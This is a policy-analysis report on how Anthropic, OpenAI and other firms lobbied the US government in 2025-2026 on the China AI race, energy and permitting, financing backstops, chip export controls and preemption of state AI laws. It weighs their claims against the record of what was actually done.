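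China's government wants to be strong in AI. According to Anthropic, it has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its military hopes to use AI to surpass the US military. But AI+, the policy Anthropic describes in most detail, is a drive to use AI across the economy and the state, which is a different goal from being first to automate AI research. Anthropic is also not a neutral source on Beijing's intentions.

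China's behavior on chips is also ambiguous. Washington agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, but none had reached China by April 2026, and Feith thought resistance in Beijing might be one reason. Such resistance would be surprising from a government convinced that the next two years would be decisive, since it should want every chip it can get. But Feith also suggested that officials may have wanted to force companies to buy from Huawei, or that buyers may have been waiting for better chips or already getting them by other routes.

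### A race that creates its own danger

Some critics think talk of a decisive lead could cause the conflict its proponents warn about. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI and wanted to act before their advantage became permanent. The danger depends on what Chinese leaders believe, so it could arise even if leads don't compound. Stronger claims about compounding also make waiting look more dangerous to the side that is behind.

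*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes the threat itself, arguing that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a danger to others. Anthropic answers that the Chinese government already hacks companies and agencies abroad and sells surveillance technology to other autocrats. Those activities are evidence of some threat to other countries, but they fall well short of showing that China would use an AI lead to dominate them.

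Supporters of a larger lead reply that it makes cooperation easier. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. Anthropic adds that close competition would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Bessent's example is some evidence that a modest lead doesn't prevent talks, but it can't show how Beijing would respond to the overwhelming lead that Anthropic wants. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's proposals in September, which paired a slowdown with tighter chip controls.

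Even people who accept that the lead matters draw opposite conclusions from how short it is. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that slowing down would help Beijing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making very advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would therefore pause and negotiate with China, resuming only if talks failed, and then slowly. Neither Bauschard nor Lifland wants the United States to give up AI while China continues regardless, so both accept that there is a rival and disagree with Amodei about how to treat it.

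### What changes when AI becomes a security matter

In ordinary economic policy, the sponsor of a costly measure must show that it will probably do more good than harm. When officials see a threat to national survival, even a small chance of disaster can justify such a measure, and those who want to wait have to prove their case instead. Political scientists call this shift securitization. The compounding argument strongly encourages it, because if a lost lead can never be regained, officials have no time to gather evidence before acting.

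Chip exports are an example. Barring American companies from selling one of their best products in a huge market would be hard to defend as trade policy. Feith defended it by saying that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. He also saw no conflict between strict export controls and light regulation at home.

Treating AI as a national-security matter also affects whom the rules bind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China. American policy then settled on helping domestic companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. Concern about misuse by anyone would have been a reason for rules on all developers, including American ones.

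The national-security label doesn't always favor the companies that use it. It made Anthropic's request for federal testing sound more urgent, as well as OpenAI's request on copyright. The label doesn't show whether either request would lengthen the American lead, or by how much.

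## Requests for energy, permits and public finance

In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wanted different chip export policies, but all three asked for help with electricity. Anthropic and OpenAI, which went into the most detail, wanted faster permits and federal money for infrastructure. Both also proposed using national-security powers to bypass ordinary procedures.

### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

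A gigawatt is roughly enough power for a small American city, and the United States has about 1,251 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to OpenAI's infrastructure policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). In its March filing, Anthropic took its projection that training one frontier model in 2027 would require five gigawatts, multiplied it across the leading developers, and concluded that the country would need "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. It didn't explain how it arrived at the five-gigawatt projection or why it set the target at 50.

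Anthropic gave its reasoning four months later. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) relies mainly on three outside forecasts for 2028:

- SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected AI computing equipment in the United States to need 56 gigawatts, not counting cooling.
- The RAND Corporation projected 117 gigawatts for AI worldwide, by extrapolating from the growth in chip production.
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 74 to 132 gigawatts for all American data centers, with AI taking most of it.

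The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use. Half of RAND's figure is a little under 60 gigawatts, so Anthropic chose "at least 50" gigawatts as its figure for American AI.

A second calculation gives a similar answer. If a handful of American companies each need a five-gigawatt site, training takes 20 to 25 gigawatts. Many experts expected inference (running finished models for users) to need at least as much, for a total of 40 to 50 gigawatts or more.

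Anthropic's figures had also become more modest since March. The company now expected a training run to use two gigawatts in 2027 and five only in 2028. The 50-gigawatt figure had referred to new capacity by 2027 but now referred to total capacity by 2028, which is easier to reach because it allows another year and includes existing data centers.

Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagree about the estimates. One leading forecast from 2023 put AI's needs in 2028 at only 14 to 19 gigawatts worldwide. Anthropic's estimate of American demand also partly reflects a goal, because it was derived from global demand by assuming that the United States must keep its share of the world's data centers to stay ahead.

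The case for faster permits depends on timing. A gigawatt-scale data center takes up to two years to build, so a developer that wants one running by 2028 needs its approvals in 2026. But a new power plant typically waits four to six years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average.

Anthropic's main solution was for the federal government to lease Defense and Energy Department sites for data centers, close to other federal land suitable for solar or geothermal power. Developers could then avoid state and local zoning, but they would have to go through review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve. The government can speed up that review, for example by studying the general effects of data centers before anyone picks a site.

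Anthropic suggested the Defense Production Act as a last resort for making utilities connect a data center. This Cold War law lets the president put orders needed for national defense ahead of others. Anthropic believed the executive branch could do what was needed without new powers from Congress.

Anthropic had a direct commercial interest in these requests. In November 2025 it announced the first large data centers of its own, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). Until then it had relied on cloud partners such as Amazon and Google.

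### OpenAI's March proposals

In OpenAI's March submission, Lehane asked for more kinds of help but gave no target for power. He proposed a National Transmission Highway Act, as ambitious as the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to expand power lines, fiber-optic cables and gas pipelines. He also wanted "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits, where projects might get a national-security waiver from environmental review.

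He asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to make data centers' orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear "rated orders", which suppliers must fill first. This could shorten the wait for a data center, but it wouldn't produce more turbines in the short run, so a utility that had ordered one for another purpose would wait longer.

For financing, Lehane endorsed a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans, and "government offtake and guarantees". He presented these as ideas the administration had already proposed. Offtake means the government commits in advance to buy some of a project's output, in this case computing power.

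Lehane noted that the cost of data centers was especially hard on newcomers competing with hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. OpenAI was one of these newcomers, while Google and Microsoft could pay for much of their construction out of profits. His national-security argument was that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure, and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States moved too slowly.

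### The letter of October 27

Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again on October 27, this time mostly about electricity. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, to close what he called the "electron gap" with China. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51.

He did not explain how he arrived at 100 gigawatts a year, saying only that it would cover ordinary demand, replace retiring plants and "fuel American AI dominance". That is about twice what the country added in 2024 and equals 8% of its existing capacity. The target covers the whole economy, whereas Anthropic's 50 gigawatts were for AI alone.

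| Date | Source | Figure | What it covers | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | 5 GW | One training run in 2027 | None |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | 50 GW | New power for AI by 2027 | Training needs of several developers |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | 2 GW, then 5 GW | One training run in 2027, then 2028 | Its own projections and outside experts |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | At least 50 GW | All American AI in 2028 | Three outside forecasts |
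| October 2025 | Lehane | 100 GW a year | New power for all uses | China's additions; no calculation |

The comparison with China doesn't show how much power American AI needs. Most of the capacity China added in 2024 was solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than their capacity suggests, and China also needs the power for factories, homes and vehicles. Lehane wrote that China accounted for more than half of global growth and that the United States contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%," but the 12% matches the American addition as a share of China's. If 51 gigawatts were 12% of the global total, the whole world would have added 425 gigawatts, which is less than China added alone. China was still building far faster than the United States.

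The most valuable financial request was probably Lehane's proposal to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. Congress had created the credit to bring chip factories to the United States. It is worth 35% of an investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers, had over $400 billion of investment planned for the next three years. If all of that qualified, OpenAI and its partners would share $140 billion in credits, though some of the spending would probably not qualify.

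Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and raw materials, for a national reserve of copper and other materials, and for faster reviews under the clean air and clean water laws. In a shorter passage, he repeated OpenAI's request for relief from some state AI laws.

### The dispute over a backstop

Nine days later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", Tangermann reported in *No Bailouts*. With a federal loan guarantee, taxpayers repay the lenders if the borrower can't, so the lenders accept a lower interest rate. Friar soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

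On November 6, Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out any federal bailout for AI. The next day, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Altman's denial fits poorly with what OpenAI had written. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories. But two months earlier, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* had supported federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and had listed lower financing costs for those companies among the benefits. Chips are the largest cost of an AI data center, so the two positions are consistent only if a guarantee for the chips doesn't count as a guarantee for the data center. Lehane's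 March request for "guarantees" is more ambiguous, because he may have meant promises to buy computing power rather than to repay loans.

Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) distinguishes between underwriting OpenAI's own data centers, which the company said it didn't want, and manufacturing subsidies that would help it indirectly. This distinction is fair for the loans to transformer makers but less convincing for the tax credit, which would go directly to companies that build data centers. The credit would also cost taxpayers money even if a project succeeded, whereas a guarantee costs them money mainly when a project fails. DZRH News' *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025) reported that Altman repeated the request for the credit on November 7, a day after his denial.

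In a November 18 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, compared the denials with the two letters. She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until Washington had no choice but to rescue it. She also wrote that OpenAI wanted Defense Production Act money that could prop up its data centers. She overstated this point, because Lehane's October letter had asked for that money for manufacturers and suppliers. OpenAI had asked for public money, but neither letter contains a request for a rescue if the company failed.

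### What the government did

Federal officials were working on the problem before the March submissions. The Biden administration met with hyperscalers in September 2024 and then created a task force on AI data centers, according to the White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025). In its filing, Anthropic praised Trump for making energy a priority from his first day in office.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised faster permits for data centers and power plants. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called this part of the plan consistent with the company's own submission. The day the plan came out, Trump signed an order telling agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and make federal land available. He also told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for such projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants,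 tax incentives and offtake agreements. Lehane had listed much the same tools in March. Officials who ruled out a backstop in November were therefore rejecting a rescue of AI companies but not all subsidies.

OpenAI's *Response to Department of Energy*, sent in May, made proposals for using the department's land for AI data centers. In July, the day after the plan came out, the department chose four of its sites for such centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Data centers on federal land avoid local zoning but still need power.

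The government acted more slowly on grid connections. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to speed up connections for large users such as data centers, according to the National Law Review. Lehane's letter welcoming the move came four days later, so the letter can't have caused it, but earlier requests might have contributed. Anthropic in July and OpenAI in September had suggested faster connections for data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

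FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large users. The Department of Energy (2026) praised the orders as critical to innovation and national security. But the orders changed no rules by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They also fell short of what the administration had wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

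In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM had proposed cutting power to large users during shortages if they hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC found that this part of the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

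The grid operators filed their reforms on November 16. PJM proposed to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could remove much of the wait, but projects would still need time afterward to build any required grid upgrades. Under Anthropic's schedule, a data center opening in 2028 needed its approvals in 2026, so these reforms probably come too late for many such projects.

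States and towns kept much of their power to slow construction. Anthropic had named state and local zoning among the most common reasons that energy projects fail, and conceded that Washington had limited means to speed up those decisions. Household electricity bills also caused resistance. The Energy Department said that FERC's orders would help keep data centers from shifting costs onto existing customers, and linked the orders to Trump's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge". By 2026, states were taking a more active role and special electricity rates for large users were spreading, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. These rates can address concerns about bills, but they do little for neighbors who object to the noise, the water use or the building itself.

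### Whether ordinary demand would be enough

In the October letter, Lehane based his requests on jobs, economic growth, competition with China and the popularity of ChatGPT, whose weekly users had doubled since March to over 800 million. He mentioned AGI only in describing OpenAI's mission, gave no date for it, and didn't mention automated AI research.

User growth supports a request for more power, but it doesn't determine how much. OpenAI had written in September that the number of ChatGPT messages was doubling every eight months, or multiplying by about 2.8 each year. In March, it had also written that the cost of using a given level of AI falls tenfold a year. If both trends continued and people kept using models of the same ability, the cost of answering all their messages would fall by about 70% a year. Cost is only a rough guide to electricity use, but OpenAI's need for so much new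 power seems to depend on people moving to newer models that do more computing for each answer. OpenAI could bet on such better products without expecting AI to improve itself.

Anthropic's request depends more on training frontier models. Up to half of its 50 gigawatts were for training, so a country that only wanted to run existing models could manage with far less. Anthropic justified training ever larger models by saying that their abilities had grown predictably with computing power. It also warned that if developers couldn't get power at home, they might move training abroad, where foreign governments could more easily steal or interfere with their models. Neither argument depends on automated AI research, although the second does depend on the models being valuable enough to steal.

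Some of the requests depend more than others on the national-security argument. Growing demand is a good reason to build transmission lines and shorten permit reviews, since other industries and households would benefit too. But to get priority for turbines under the Defense Production Act, or a national-security waiver from environmental review, a company has to persuade officials that its data centers matter to the country's defense, however many customers it has.

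A forecast of automated AI research would have strengthened that case, because if a lead compounds, a year's delay in getting power could do much more damage than a year of lost sales. OpenAI already had such a forecast when it sent the letter. On October 28, the next day, Altman announced the goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

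In the same presentation, Altman put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion, as The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported. He hoped eventually to add a gigawatt of computing every week, or 52 a year, which is slightly more than the generating capacity the United States added in 2024. A day earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for the power without mentioning the research goal that Altman presented publicly alongside these plans.

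## Requests on chip exports, where the companies disagreed

Chip export rules, unlike electricity policy, could help one company at another's expense. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for tighter limits, and OpenAI asked for a bigger market abroad. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed the main new limits altogether. The White House mostly sided with Nvidia for the next year and a half. By early December 2026, though, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills that Anthropic supports into a defense bill that Trump would find hard to veto.

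### The diffusion rule

The companies were responding to a rule that the Biden administration published on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Controls dating from 2022 already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The new Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, required a license for exports anywhere in the world but exempted many countries and buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A senior official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of China's and that "every minute counts", Defense One (2025) reported.

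The rule divided countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, which could buy chips without limit. Tier 3 was China and other countries under an American arms embargo, which remained under the existing tight restrictions. All other countries, including India, Poland and the Gulf states, were in Tier 2 and faced caps on their purchases. MeriTalk put the number of countries facing caps at about 120.

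According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each Tier 2 country could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and didn't count toward the cap.

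A company that met strict security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. These purchases did not count toward the country's cap, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Even this larger allowance was one generation short of what BIS thought a company needed to train the most advanced models. The aim was to let other countries use AI while keeping frontier training in the United States and allied countries.

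### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted

One of Anthropic's (2025) four main requests about chips in its March filing was for export controls on the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China. In July, Anthropic explained that the H20 mattered because of its fast memory. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip had memory as fast. Reinforcement learning also requires generating a lot of text, so the H20 could help China build frontier models as well as run them.

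The other requests were meant to stop smuggling. Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked for more money for BIS to enforce the rules, and for a lower limit on orders that needed no license. The limit was 1,700 chips, worth about $40 million. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published in April, warned that smugglers could place many orders just under the limit. Each buyer could use the exemption only once a year, so smugglers would have needed many buyers, but the paper added that Chinese firms were quickly setting up shell companies abroad. Thirty shell companies could have bought 51,000 chips without a license, more than the cap for a whole country.

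In April, Anthropic proposed loosening the limits on Tier 2 countries, so that those with secure data centers could buy more chips if they signed agreements. It also predicted that by 2027, training AI could cost ten times as much on older chips as on the latest American ones, based on computing power doubling every two years. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes more than six years to develop, so the prediction applies to a country that in 2027 is still using chips from about 2020. China's own chipmakers have improved since 2020.

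In OpenAI's filing, Lehane treated export policy largely as a question of sales. He used two marketing terms, "total addressable market" for the whole world except China and its few allies, and "serviceable addressable market" for the countries that would prefer to build on democratic AI. He wanted the US government to win over as many countries in the second group as possible. He proposed keeping the three tiers but ending the caps on countries. He also wanted the government to coordinate bans on Huawei's chips around the world.

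| Countries | Diffusion rule | Anthropic | Lehane for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: close allies | No limits on chips | No change | Admit any low-risk country that commits to democratic AI |
| Tier 2: most others | 50,000 chips per country, with exceptions | Keep the caps, lower the 1,700-chip threshold, allow more for secure countries | End the caps, and include only countries that have let chips leak to China |
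| Tier 3: China and others | Strict controls | Add the H20 | Keep strict controls, and perhaps extend them |

The two companies were closer on China than on the rest of the world. Lehane suggested extending the controls to chips needed for "large-scale inference and RL training", meaning running models and training them by reinforcement learning. The H20 was good at both, although he didn't name it. The companies mainly disagreed about Tier 2 countries, where OpenAI saw customers but Anthropic was concerned about chip smuggling.

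### Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

Nvidia called the diffusion rule "sweeping overreach". Microsoft argued that it "goes beyond what's needed" (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). Google was milder, asking for "balanced" controls in its March filing.

These positions match what each company sells. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips provided 67% of the world's AI computing capacity and Google's provided 18%, according to figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Google and Microsoft also rent out computing. Under the rule, even an approved American cloud company could put no more than 7% of its AI computing in any one Tier 2 country and no more than 25% outside Tier 1.

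Anthropic sold neither chips nor data center space, so the caps cost it little directly. In February 2025, Amodei told an interviewer that the rule was "of less immediate concern to me", but two months later Anthropic defended it in detail.

### The White House sides with Nvidia

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the diffusion rule. On April 30, Anthropic warned against any delay because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips. On May 13, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement.

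The country caps were thus gone, as OpenAI had wanted, but so were the tiers it had wanted to keep. The changes Anthropic had requested to the rule no longer mattered. Nvidia came closest to getting what it wanted. None of this shows that the companies' filings persuaded anyone, since the administration was already reviewing Biden's AI policies and European officials had also objected to the rule.

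Anthropic briefly had more success on the H20. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licenses to sell the chip to China, but it reversed course in July. Anthropic publicly objected to the reversal on the day the AI Action Plan came out, noting that the plan itself treated denying adversaries advanced computing as a matter of national security. In December, Trump also agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

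White House AI adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for selling chips to China because China would find it harder to develop better chips of its own if it depended on American technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*. Anthropic answered that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency no matter what the United States sold it.

Experience with the H200 has not supported the White House's strategy, because Chinese customers can't become dependent on chips they don't receive. No H200s had reached China by April 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under license and told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from weaker chips. These events only partly support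 Anthropic's position, because pressure in Washington may also explain why Nvidia stopped selling H200s.

The lack of deliveries came despite US approval. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported that documents showed the administration had approved huge sales to Chinese companies. Mark (2026), in the investment blog post *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, puts the figure at 579,868 H200s. If that is right, Washington approved more than eleven times as many chips for China as the diffusion rule's basic cap would have allowed for a country like India.

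### Congress moves the other way

In February 2026, Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat. After their meeting, Warren told reporters that she and Jim Banks, a Republican, would introduce a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act. At the time, the bill included a two-year ban on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. A House committee had already approved the bill in January over Sacks's opposition, so Amodei was adding to an effort that was well under way.

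In 2025, Nvidia and the White House helped keep an earlier proposal by Banks, the GAIN AI Act, out of the annual defense bill. The act would have made chip companies fill American orders before exporting to China. Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). It's unclear how much of this went toward chip controls, because the totals cover every subject. The subjects Stan lists for Anthropic and OpenAI are cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement.

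In September, Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. The group had asked Congress to drop three chip bills from the next defense bill, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026), and called its opposition the "broad consensus position" of its members. This suggests that Google and OpenAI opposed the bills, but a trade group's letter is weak evidence of any one member's position. OpenAI had supported strict controls on China in 2025, and it returned to export controls in a June 2026 policy blueprint.

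A scandal then helped the bills. Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. American authorities suspect the former executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump vouched for him. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

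On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the law. The same day, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, supported the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval that the bills needed to join the defense package. As of December 4, Congress had four bills before it:

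- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips that they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips in data centers abroad.

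Congressional leaders plan to put the first three in the defense bill, along with language on remote access. None is law yet. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gave a chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Trump wants the military funding in the defense bill, which makes a veto less likely.

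### What each position gained

Anthropic's position looks like a poor way to win favor with the White House, but that wasn't obvious in March 2025. Trump had begun restricting chip technology in his first term, and Anthropic praised him for it in its filing, so the company may have thought its request was safe. Its objection in July 2025 and Amodei's meetings in February 2026 are better evidence of conviction, because by then Anthropic knew that the White House disagreed. Leaving the trade group is weaker evidence, because the White House had by then given technical help on the bills and Anthropic was mainly defying its own industry.

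Anthropic also stood to gain commercially, since chip limits hold back rivals such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The GAIN AI Act would have given American chip buyers, including the cloud companies that supply Anthropic, priority over Chinese ones. But OpenAI has the same Chinese rivals and still emphasized selling abroad more than Anthropic did, so competition with those rivals doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

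Export controls have since limited Anthropic's business too. In its March 2025 filing, the company asked for restrictions on exporting certain model weights. In 2026, the administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's own models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited the models' hacking abilities and a reported way around their safeguards.

OpenAI took less of a risk. Nvidia and much of the industry also wanted to end the caps, and OpenAI could support strict controls on China without fighting publicly over the H20. Because others wanted the caps ended too, it's hard to credit OpenAI with the result.

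### Why this request depends most on a compounding lead

New power lines would be useful even if AI stopped improving, whereas with chip controls the United States gives up sales and strains relations with allies to slow China down. The American Action Forum expects controls to delay China rather than stop it, as Western controls delayed the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, so the case for them depends on how much a delay is worth.

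A delay is much more valuable if a lead compounds, but either way it gives Chinese chipmakers a period with less foreign competition at home. Amodei and Sacks also disagree about how valuable a delay is. Keeping China dependent on American chips would deprive Huawei of customers, but the benefit would come over many years. It therefore matters far more to someone who expects a contest lasting decades than to someone who expects the decisive period to come by 2028.

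The proposed 18-month Blackwell ban, for example, would last until the middle of 2028 if it became law this month. That would cover the dates Anthropic gave for powerful AI and March 2028, OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. The ban would apply when chips mattered most if those forecasts are right, but if they are several years too early, it could expire before the critical period, after giving China another reason to build its own chips.

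Other arguments for controls don't depend on a compounding lead. Amodei feared a China whose AI only matched America's. Warren told the December hearing that she had met no American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). On its own, the military argument supports screening buyers rather than cutting off a whole country, but it supports a broader ban if civilian buyers pass chips on to the military.

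Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that controls would help the United States keep a "durable lead", but it didn't explain what would make the lead last. Scott told the hearing that the AI race would have a winner, but his opening statement was about smuggling, remote access and corporate loyalty rather than AI that improves itself. Congress was close to acting without relying on the argument about self-improving AI, which is the one that would make a temporary ban most valuable.

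The American lead over China also depends on more than chips. In July 2026, Chhabra of Anthropic estimated the lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By that estimate, distillation had cut the lead by about half. A ban on chip sales would not by itself stop distillation.

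## Requests to override state AI laws

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state rules on frontier models. Anthropic made no such request, and that June its chief executive publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Congress has passed none of the broad preemption proposals. California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety, took effect in January 2026. Readers can compare its duties with the claim that state laws would help China.

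### OpenAI's proposed exchange

In OpenAI's March filing, Lehane put preemption first among his proposals and described it as an exchange. Companies would work voluntarily with the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. The government would learn about their models' abilities and risks, and could set up testing at secure federal sites. In return, participating companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

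Under this plan, a company that stayed out would still have to obey state law, whereas ordinary preemption cancels a state rule for everyone. Joining would have required little, since Lehane set no minimum for what a company had to share and no consequence if testing found a danger. The AI Safety Institute already had agreements with American developers, including Anthropic, so some companies might have gained legal protection for what they were already doing.

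One reason Lehane gave was that state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. That number covered AI bills of every kind, whereas the liability protection he described applied to rules on frontier model security. Many bills never become law. By July, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Lehane named only one example, California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

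His other argument was that state laws would benefit China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese rivals. The laws might also reduce the quality and quantity of data available to American developers. He did not estimate how much time or money companies would lose because of any state law.

In his October letter, Lehane dropped the broad appeal for relief from hundreds of bills. He asked for preemption only "if companies partner with the CAISI", the renamed AI Safety Institute, and that partnership would still be voluntary. He accepted that states could experiment with policies on child safety, AI education and job training. But he now wanted protection from state rules on frontier model "security and safety", whereas in March he had written only "security". California's governor had signed SB 53 four weeks earlier, so the request now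 applied to an enacted law.

### What the other companies wanted

Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws without offering anything specific in return. It called the regulation of frontier models "properly a federal prerogative" and wanted a single national framework focused on security and innovation. According to Platformer, Google also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

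Meta warned that differing state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*. Uber and JPMorgan Chase also asked for federal law to override state AI laws. Neither company trains frontier models, which suggests much of the demand came from an ordinary business preference for one set of rules.

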